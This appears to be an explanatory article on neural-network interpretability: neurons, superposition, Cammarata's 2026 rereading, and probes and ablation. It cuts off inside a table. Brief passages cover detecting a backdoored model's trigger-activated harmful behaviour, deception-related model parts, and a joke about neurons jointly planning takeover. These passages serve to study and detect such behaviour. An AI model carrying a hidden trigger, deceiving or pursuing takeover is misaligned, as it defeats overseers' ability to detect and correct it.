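# Studying trained AI systems like brains, or building systems to be understood

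## Systems that are trained and systems that are written

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers chosen by an automatic procedure called training. The best-known AI systems of recent years, including chat assistants, have such a network at their core. Their makers can test a network and sell access to it without being able to explain how it arrives at a given answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, includes among the reasons AI risks are hard to manage that the models' inner workings "remain poorly understood". Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain these inner workings. People in and around the field disagree about how to do this, and their disagreement begins with the difference between written programs and trained networks.

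### A program that someone wrote

The computational neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), used the cash register at a supermarket checkout as his example of a machine that processes information. A program for the job can be very short:

```
total = 0
for each item in the basket:
    total = total + price of the item
show total
```

Marr listed four rules that shoppers take for granted, and the program follows them. Buying nothing should cost nothing, so the total starts at zero. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Addition has both of those properties. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall, so a refund goes through the loop as a negative price. Marr concluded that these rules together determine the operation, which is addition. So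 the third line has a plus sign rather than a multiplication sign because of how shopping works, not how computers work.

Real software can run to millions of lines, and nobody remembers why many of them were written. But a person or program wrote each line for a purpose, and a patient reader can usually work out what it was.

### A network that someone trained

Now give the same job to the smallest possible neural network. It takes two prices, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a number of its own and adds the results:

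y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are the network's weights, which stay the same for every customer. The value y is an activation, a number that the network computes for each input.

This network learns to add from examples with known answers, without anyone writing the rule for addition. Training starts from random weights, say 0.2 and 0.6. For prices of 3 and 4, the network outputs 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3, which is 4 below the right answer of 7. The developer has chosen the objective of minimizing the squared error, and calculus gives the rate at which that squared error changes as each weight changes: −24 for the first weight and −32 for the second. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.44 and 0.92, and the same two prices now give 5, which halves the error. After enough steps on enough different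 pairs of small prices, both weights settle at 1, so the network outputs the sum of the two prices.

Nobody wrote those two 1s. In this case it hardly matters, because anyone can look at them and see what they do.

A useful network has many such units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it, usually adds a constant, and puts the result through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without that function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The resulting activation feeds into the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the input is text in numerical form and the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

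Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes a training process much like the toy example's, but at a much larger scale. Developers don't know how to choose good values for the weights, so they begin with random ones. The network predicts the next word of a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples they select and on rewards for answers that people prefer, and each round changes the weights again.

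During training, parts of the network come to track properties of the input that nobody chose in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers of an image network may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects. These properties are called features, and an example in a language model would be "French text". Features don't each have a neuron to themselves, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things that look unrelated. Researchers therefore tend to define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' values, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) does.

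Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has put everything the makers of a network write into one file of code, *microgpt* (2026). The file loads a set of documents, lays out the architecture (how many layers there are and which numbers feed into which), defines the objective and runs the training loop. Karpathy calls this the complete algorithm and everything else "just efficiency". Mohan, in *the annotated microgpt*, counts 4,192 parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. The code gives them random starting values, and no line assigns any of them its final value or a purpose.

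Karpathy had already made the general point in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017) that programmers write ordinary software line by line, but no human writes a neural network's weights. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison has quoted, Karpathy treats the training data and architecture as the network's real source code, and training as the compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run. The comparison is useful, but it somewhat overstates how much the training data and architecture reveal. Someone who reads an ordinary program closely can predict most of what the compiled version will do, which isn't possible from reading a language model's training data and architecture.

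In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the now common remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human programmed it to, but when an AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He compares the makers of AI systems to growers, who choose the species and supply the water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant.

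Amodei also calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is open to dispute. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) cites the steam engine, which people used for a long time before thermodynamics explained how it worked. That is a fair reply up to a point, but the builder of an early engine, despite having no good theory of heat, could say what every valve and piston was for. No one chose the weights of a language model one by one for a purpose, and there are too many to examine individually afterwards. A single modern system has hundreds of billions, enough to cover whole cities if printed out, according to Cal Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

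A system can count as written even if no person wrote it. Hackaday's *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk* (2026) describes a chatbot for 1990s PCs. One AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, wrote the program in C, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, trained the network. The network has 367,000 parameters, which take up 380 kilobytes and hold about 3,500 facts. If the text on the screen came out garbled, a person could read the C code and find the faulty line. The chatbot also freely makes up answers to questions outside those facts, and these errors have no faulty line to find because they can come from the parameters while the code runs correctly.

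### Marr's three levels

Marr used a cash register to distinguish three levels at which one has to understand such a machine. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because the rules about bills call for addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way the machine represents the things it works on. A cash register usually works with decimal digits, adding the rightmost ones first and carrying when a column goes above 9. The bottom level is the physical form, the wires and transistors. The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds on paper may follow the same procedure as the register without using transistors, and a register that worked in Roman numerals would need a different procedure to reach the same total.

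The bottom level of a neural network is as much numerical as physical. It includes the chips, but the weights and the activations they produce distinguish one network from another.

A programmer works down these levels in order, deciding what to compute and then how, and leaves the transistors to the manufacturer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also define a trained network's objective explicitly, so part of the top level is well understood from the start, but nobody defines the algorithms and representations at the middle level beforehand. At the bottom level, a developer can read every weight and record every activation, though outsiders often cannot, because companies keep the weights of many leading systems private. Neuroscientists would envy such data, as Quanta Magazine remarks, but the data alone do not explain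 how the network works.

Marr compared a scientist who looks only at neurons to explain perception with someone who looks only at feathers to explain how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. A researcher who tries to understand a trained system by starting from a list of its weights has the same problem.

The choice of level also affects whether two explanations agree. Researchers have trained many small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock face, and have disagreed about how the networks do it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to confusing one level with another. The circuits, meaning the sets of internal parts that carry out the addition, behaved differently from one network to another, but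 a more abstract description of the solution fitted all the networks. Two people can therefore disagree about whether two networks add in the same way and both be right.

### Four questions about a failure

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that making an explanation more complicated can make it harder to understand without making it any less of an explanation. On that view, every output of a network already has an explanation, which is the list of all the multiplications that produced it. But when the output is wrong, that list doesn't help the person who has to fix the system. They want to know where the failure arose, why it arose there, when it will happen again, and whether a repair has removed it.

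All four answers are easy to find for a short written program. Suppose a programmer who worries about typing mistakes adds a line to the shop program that skips any price below zero. Refunds then disappear from the bill. The failure arose in the new line because that line treats every negative price as a mistake, which breaks Marr's rule about returned goods. It will happen again for every basket that contains a refund, and only for those. Once the programmer deletes the line, anyone can read the remaining four lines and see that the fault is gone.

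A failure in a trained network looks different. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 and 17% accuracy when it was 29. Ku and colleagues explain the gap from the top level. A network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and 30 presumably appears in writing more often than 29. The same reasoning predicts similar gaps on other tasks, and experiments have found them. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

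That answer explains well when the error occurs and partly explains why. It doesn't identify where in the network the error arises, and it leaves open how to repair it. The developer could train the model on thousands of lists with 29 letters, and the score for 29 would probably rise. But the developer would need more testing to find out whether the training had removed the underlying tendency or only this instance of it, because there is no line of code to read.

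Looking inside a network does not automatically settle these questions either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that information can be present in a network without playing any role in what the network does, so a researcher might find the correct count in some middle layer and still not know whether the output depends on it. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers with strong evidence that a fact sits in one part of a language model have sometimes changed it by editing a different part, so where a fact is stored is a less definite question than it sounds. It also reports that when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function, so removing the component responsible for a fault may not fix it.

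Some researchers take the trained network as it is and search it for the missing middle level, using probes, which read information off the activations, and ablations, which disable a part to see what changes. Others think the systems people depend on should be built from parts that each have a specification, a precise statement of what the part must do. A machine-checked proof can then establish in advance how the whole system will behave under stated assumptions. A third group still trains networks but constrains the training, hoping it will produce parts that people can understand.

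## The case for studying trained networks as scientists study brains

Nobody designed the mechanism inside a trained network, so researchers who want to know how it works have to find out by experiment. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, describes the process in an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*. Researchers see which parts of a model become active in different contexts, guess what one of them does, and turn it off to check whether the behaviour stops. Ameisen says people rarely analyse a program this way, but would use this approach to try to understand a mouse.

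This approach also has a practical attraction. Capable trained networks already exist and people rely on them, so a method that works on a network as it stands can be useful straight away, without anyone having to build a replacement that performs as well. According to an article in Hyperdimensional, full success would let developers turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and monitor a working model with something close to a perfect brain scan. The article adds that the field is very far from this.

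However, neuroscientists have studied brains for decades and have only begun to understand them, which raises the question of why the same approach should work better on artificial networks.

### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

In a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why he thinks artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, though he admits to knowing little about neuroscience.

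A neuroscientist can record from only some of the neurons in a brain, has limited choice about which ones, and can present only so many stimuli. Someone studying a trained network can record every neuron's response to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise and the neurons don't tire. If the first experiment misses something, the researcher can test the same neurons again, and they will not have changed.

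Researchers can also inspect every connection in a trained network. Neuroscientists work hard to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and even a finished map (a connectome) would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In a trained network, those strengths are the weights, which are stored in a file. Olah thinks a researcher who is willing to look can read algorithms directly from the weights, as anyone can with a network that adds two prices using two weights of 1.

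Image networks also have fewer distinct neurons than their size suggests, because many of them reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Each neuron then has thousands of copies, and understanding one means understanding them all. Olah puts the first stage of human visual cortex at about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014, have only about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a person to look at each. This advantage has faded more than the others. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and today's leading models have millions.

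A harder problem in both fields is to separate what a neuron responds to from what often appears alongside it. A neuron that fires for photographs of dogs might respond to the whole head, an ear, or the way fur parts. For artificial networks, Olah recommends feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly alters the image to make the neuron fire more strongly. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so if the picture shows a complete dog's head, the neuron probably responds to heads, and if it shows only an eye, probably to eyes. Olah notes that the procedure needs extra constraints to produce pictures people can recognise, and that those constraints influence what appears.

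Researchers can also make exact changes to a trained network. For example, they can silence a neuron by overwriting a number. Olah cites Bau and colleagues, who in 2018 removed trees and windows from generated pictures by silencing particular neurons, and Hilton and colleagues, who in 2020 made a trained agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large piece of a network from scratch and inserted their version into the model.

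Finally, two laboratories can study the same network with identical weights, whereas every animal has its own brain and eventually dies. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and he once recognised the neurons in a picture that a colleague elsewhere had posted online. He also notes that the work harms no animals, though he thinks people should ask whether artificial networks might themselves deserve moral consideration at some point.

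Access to a network's internals is a very large advantage because it makes experiments easy to run, exact and repeatable. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain what is inside in terms a person could follow. The case for studying trained networks as scientists study brains therefore also depends on a claim about what those networks are like.

### Features, circuits and a neuron for cats and cars

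Olah had made that claim a year earlier with Cammarata and four co-authors in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020). They argued from InceptionV1 that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that the same features and circuits appear in different networks. For example, a person can see how the network recognises a car by reading the weights into its car detector. The detector takes input from neurons in the layer below that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights are positive for windows near the top and wheels near the bottom, and negative for windows near the bottom and wheels near the top.

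Recurrence matters because without it researchers would have to start afresh with every network. The evidence for it is mixed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which Neel Nanda co-wrote, compares GPT-2 models that began training from different random weights. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. As in the networks trained on modular addition, what recurs may be at a higher level than single neurons.

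InceptionV1 also contained a neuron that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives what was then the standard view, that the neuron had ended up with two unrelated features because, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars had none in common. Polysemantic neurons like this one make circuits hard to interpret. If the cat-and-car neuron has a strong connection to a neuron in the next layer, the weight doesn't show whether cats or cars account for it. A few such neurons would be a nuisance, but if most neurons were polysemantic, the access that Olah describes would give researchers a complete set of numbers and very few explanations.

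### The superposition hypothesis

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, one proposed explanation of it. People often confuse the two. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network might use superposition. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, far too few to describe the world. It could represent more by using combinations of neurons, and the article sketches how two neurons could represent five concepts.

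In one version of that example, the five concepts sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, one unit from the centre, and the two neurons' activations are the coordinates. "Dog" is at (1, 0), its two neighbours are at (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95), and the remaining two are at (−0.81, 0.59) and (−0.81, −0.59). A neuron in the next layer can detect dogs by subtracting 0.31 from the first coordinate and turning any negative result into zero. It gives 0.69 for "dog" and exactly 0 for each of the other four. So two neurons can hold five concepts without error, provided only one concept appears at a time. If both of dog's neighbours appear together, their first coordinates add up to 0.62, and the detector gives 0.31 although there is no dog. Researchers call this interference.

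The first of the two neurons is active for all five concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find it too polysemantic to interpret. Larger networks have much more room to represent more concepts than they have neurons, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another grows far faster than the number of neurons. Rare concepts also interfere with one another little, since they are seldom active at the same time.

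If the superposition hypothesis was right, a network could pack its concepts into neurons in many almost equally good ways, so researchers would learn almost nothing from finding two of them in the same neuron. They would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network. The usual tool for this became the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first network's activations as a longer list of separate features. *Zoom In* had already described what looked like a direct example of superposition in InceptionV1, where the car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs.

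### Cammarata's rereading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdrew much of this account, including parts he had helped write. He now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire and calls the essay a working hypothesis. He argues that networks mostly follow one learning principle, generalization, which groups similar things together, and that researchers misread the evidence for a second principle that packs unrelated things together.

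Cammarata began with the cat-and-car neuron. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, he describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spending a few seconds looking for one thing they might have in common. He decided that they shared a V shape. This reading also explains responses that the cat-and-car label would not predict, which counts in its favour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons of this kind, each of which detects one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

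The supposed circuit that stores a car feature in dog neurons is no more convincing. If the network did this, some later neuron would have to recover the car feature from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata finds none that does. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata's most informative experiment concerns network size. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the worst, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements, developed since, that help deep layers learn. He finds 99 to 100% of the new last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata reports instead that neurons in smaller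 networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks split among several neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition in this family of image networks, but it doesn't settle the matter for language models, which have to represent far more.

Cammarata's main explanation for the remaining oddities is what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires related offshoots, which can acquire offshoots of their own. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the endpoints would call it polysemantic. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses full of apparently random characters. When Cammarata decoded the characters, he found "pr" words. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he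 used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that determines what runs next.

### What the percentages measure

Neurons in modern models can have positive or negative activations, so the audit counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand 2 to 4%.

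Cammarata compares these figures with much worse ones from 2023. That year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, a model predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score reflected how well the predictions matched the real activations. The 2026 audit used a more forgiving test of whether the things that make a neuron fire add up to one main job. Mowshowitz, who admires the essay, says the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

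Working with modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The 2023 project studied the same model, whose weights have not changed since, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes another standard, whether a person can quickly find a clear hypothesis for what a neuron means. By that test, the share was already 35% in ordinary models and 60% after a change in the neurons' mathematical form.

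| Network | What counted as readable | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Most generous measure in OpenAI's automated project | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning, in a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed, counted by pole | About 90% |
| Models in *Anthropic's SoLU* | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35%, or 60% after the change |

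Cammarata concedes a good deal of this in the essay. He says the share depends on several choices, above all how far down into a neuron's weak activations the judge looks. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Judges can err in the other direction too. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated jobs came from its detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. He kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he thinks that little in interpretability depends on it and that why things share a neuron matters more.

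Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives a firmer account of how the team judged neurons. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. The team traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and sorted the neuron's firings into groups by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team ablated a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the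 repairable damage.

These tests are much better than a judge's impression, but they have limits. It is easier to tell the passages that most strongly activate a neuron from random text than from closely related text, and the simulation result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also studied a different model with different measures, so their paper does not directly check the 90% figure.

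### Other tests of the neurons

Several groups have since studied neurons in different ways, and their results mostly favour Cammarata on the narrow question of whether neurons are sensible units of study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, although its inputs alone suggest two unrelated meanings. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

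In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in a language model's residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is greatest in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons and the superposition hypothesis can still hold for the residual stream.

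The number of neurons involved is less encouraging. Tigges and colleagues found that they could ablate the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen sub-networks with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone trying to explain one wrong word can hardly read through 286,000 neurons, even if each is clearly labelled. The behaviour under study may involve far fewer, since most of those neurons support the prediction in general ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)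 found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used that result to build a method for tracing circuits.

### Labelled neurons and understood networks

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Cammarata holds that "polysemantic" often means only that nobody has found a good explanation for the neuron yet. Some cases support him, such as the encoded web addresses. But people can find a common theme in almost any pair of things, so a unifying description is worth little until it predicts new inputs correctly. The V-shape reading passes that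 test better than a label such as "things made in Italy" would for an arbitrary assortment.

Nanda's other objection applies even if Cammarata is right about every neuron. Researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, and neurons act in combination. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately silly example in which the neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks, so accurate labels for each neuron would not reveal the plan.

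Cammarata's essay compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved piece constrains the pieces around it. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pull out one fuzzy concept such as deception. Bigger models help, in his view, because their neurons are more specific and easier to recognise. He also suggests that this might be most of what the field needs, but labels that idea highly speculative. The label is fair, since nobody has yet mapped a whole large language model and checked whether the way its parts combine then becomes clear.

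Others were blunter. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates the field can so far explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton's concerns how the parts work together and Cammarata's concerns what each part responds to.

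The warmest praise came from people at OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon suggested that history might remember the essay as a major scientific moment. Another observer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that interpretability researchers were mostly calling it fine. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. OpenAI's interest is a reason to give the specialists' view more weight than the enthusiastic praise, though it has no bearing on whether the neurons are readable.

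### Settling for partial knowledge

Nanda had already given up on complete understanding as a working goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that over the past year their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's whole mechanism. They now try to directly solve problems on the way to safe advanced AI, choosing those where their skills give them an advantage and measuring progress by empirical results. They still study the inside of trained networks, but they judge a finding by whether it helps with a task, so an explanation of a small part of the network can be enough.

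Researchers can put Cammarata's neurons to that test without first deciding whether networks are clean, as Shone and Dunlap did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

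Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning best shows how partial knowledge of a network can help. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous material, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and they usually judge it by whether the model's test scores fall. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a developer looking only at the scores would have missed. Studying the neurons helped show how the methods hid it.

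## How probes, ablations and circuit tracing work

When Shone and Dunlap concluded that most unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than remove it, they relied on the difference between what a network contains and what it does with it. Hu and colleagues base a general method of inference on distinctions like this one, many of which neuroscientists had to work out first. In simplified form, they separate four claims that someone might make about a piece of information:

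1. The information is present in the network's activations.
2. The network uses it.
3. A particular part of the network has a known role in using it.
4. The roles of several parts fit together into a mechanism.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that intervene in it. Observation can show that information is present, but the other three claims need interventions.

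A network small enough to check by hand helps to keep the claims apart. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons that copy them:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = x₂

output = 2·h₁ + 0·h₂

The weights show that the output depends only on x₁, so it is easy to see whether a method gives the right answer.

### Probes

Neuroscientists who want to know what information a brain area holds often try to decode it. They record from many neurons while a person or animal looks at different pictures, then train a classifier to guess the picture from the recordings. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, include decoding among the neuroscience tools that interpretability researchers can use. The equivalent for a trained network is the probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the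 field, write the simplest kind, a linear probe, as

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the network, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ, such as a probability for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no property, the probe amounts to one extra neuron attached to the side of the network.

To train a probe for French text, a researcher collects passages labelled French or not French, runs them through the network and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Training then adjusts W and b to reduce the prediction error, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher measures accuracy on passages not used in training. In the toy network, a probe for x₂ could have weights of 0 and 1 and a constant of −0.5. It gives 0.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0, so it is always right, even though x₂ has no effect on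 the network's output.

Perfect accuracy therefore means that someone can recover x₂ from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite a similar gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise it. They also cite language models that encode grammatical properties their training task doesn't require.

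High accuracy can overstate what the network encodes. A probe for parts of speech may pick up on how common a word is, since the two are correlated. A very flexible probe may also learn the task from whatever signals it gets. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe on them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. If a simple probe scores 90% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones, its selectivity is 35 points. A larger probe that scores 97% and 93% has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the network encodes the property. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the information might be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

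Some probes need almost no training. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a hidden harmful behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. They recorded its activations on short exchanges in which the assistant either admitted or denied doing something dangerous, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. When they used the difference as the probe's weights, a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Barez and colleagues point out that the goal was detection, for which it is enough that the information is present in the activations.

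### Ablation

To find out whether an animal needs a brain area for some task, neuroscientists can destroy the area or silence it for a while. Ablation is the same experiment on a network. The researcher overwrites the activations of one part, lets the rest of the computation continue, and calculates

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the part overwritten)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the score that the model gives to the right answer.

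To ablate a neuron, a researcher must choose a value to replace its own, and the measured effect can depend on that choice. The usual choices are zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, and its value on another input picked at random, which is called resampling. In the toy network, the normal output for the input (1, 1) is 2. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output to 0, and setting it to 0.5, its average over the four possible inputs, lowers the output to 1. Resampling sets h₁ to 1 half the time, which leaves the output unchanged, and to 0 the other half, which lowers the output to 0. Ablating h₂ never changes the output because its weight is zero.

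In larger networks, the choice of replacement value can create effects that have little to do with the information a neuron carries. Suppose a neuron has a value near 10 on every input. That value carries almost no information about the input, but later layers were trained to receive it, so setting it to zero may wreck the output. Using the neuron's average avoids this problem because it removes only the variation. But if another neuron is always either 0 or 10, its average of 5 is a value that later layers have never received. Resampling takes the neuron's value from a different input, so it uses only values the neuron really takes, but it also brings in information from that input.

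Researchers can also ablate a piece of information that is spread across many neurons, if a probe can find it. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, they take the probe's weights w as a direction in the space of activations and remove whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the toy network's x₂ probe, w is (0, 1), so the activations (1, 1) become (1, 0) and the output stays at 2. For the x₁ probe, w is (1, 0), so the activations become (0, 1) and the output drops to 0. The probes are equally accurate, but the network uses only x₁.

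When ablating a part changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. If a third neuron also copied x₁, and the output were twice the larger of the two copies, a researcher could ablate either copy alone without changing the output.

### Activation patching

Neuroscientists can also stimulate neurons with a small electric current to see what the animal perceives or does. Hu and colleagues mention that such experiments, along with lesions, helped establish that face-selective neurons contribute to seeing faces. Activation patching resembles stimulation but is more precise, because it copies in a value that the network computed on another input.

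It takes three runs of the network. In the clean run, the researcher gives the network an input that produces the behaviour and saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the input is similar but doesn't produce the behaviour. The third run repeats the corrupted input, except that the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The score is the share of the behaviour that comes back:

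recovery = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

A score of 1 means the patch restored the behaviour completely, and 0 means it had no effect. In the toy network, M is the output.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
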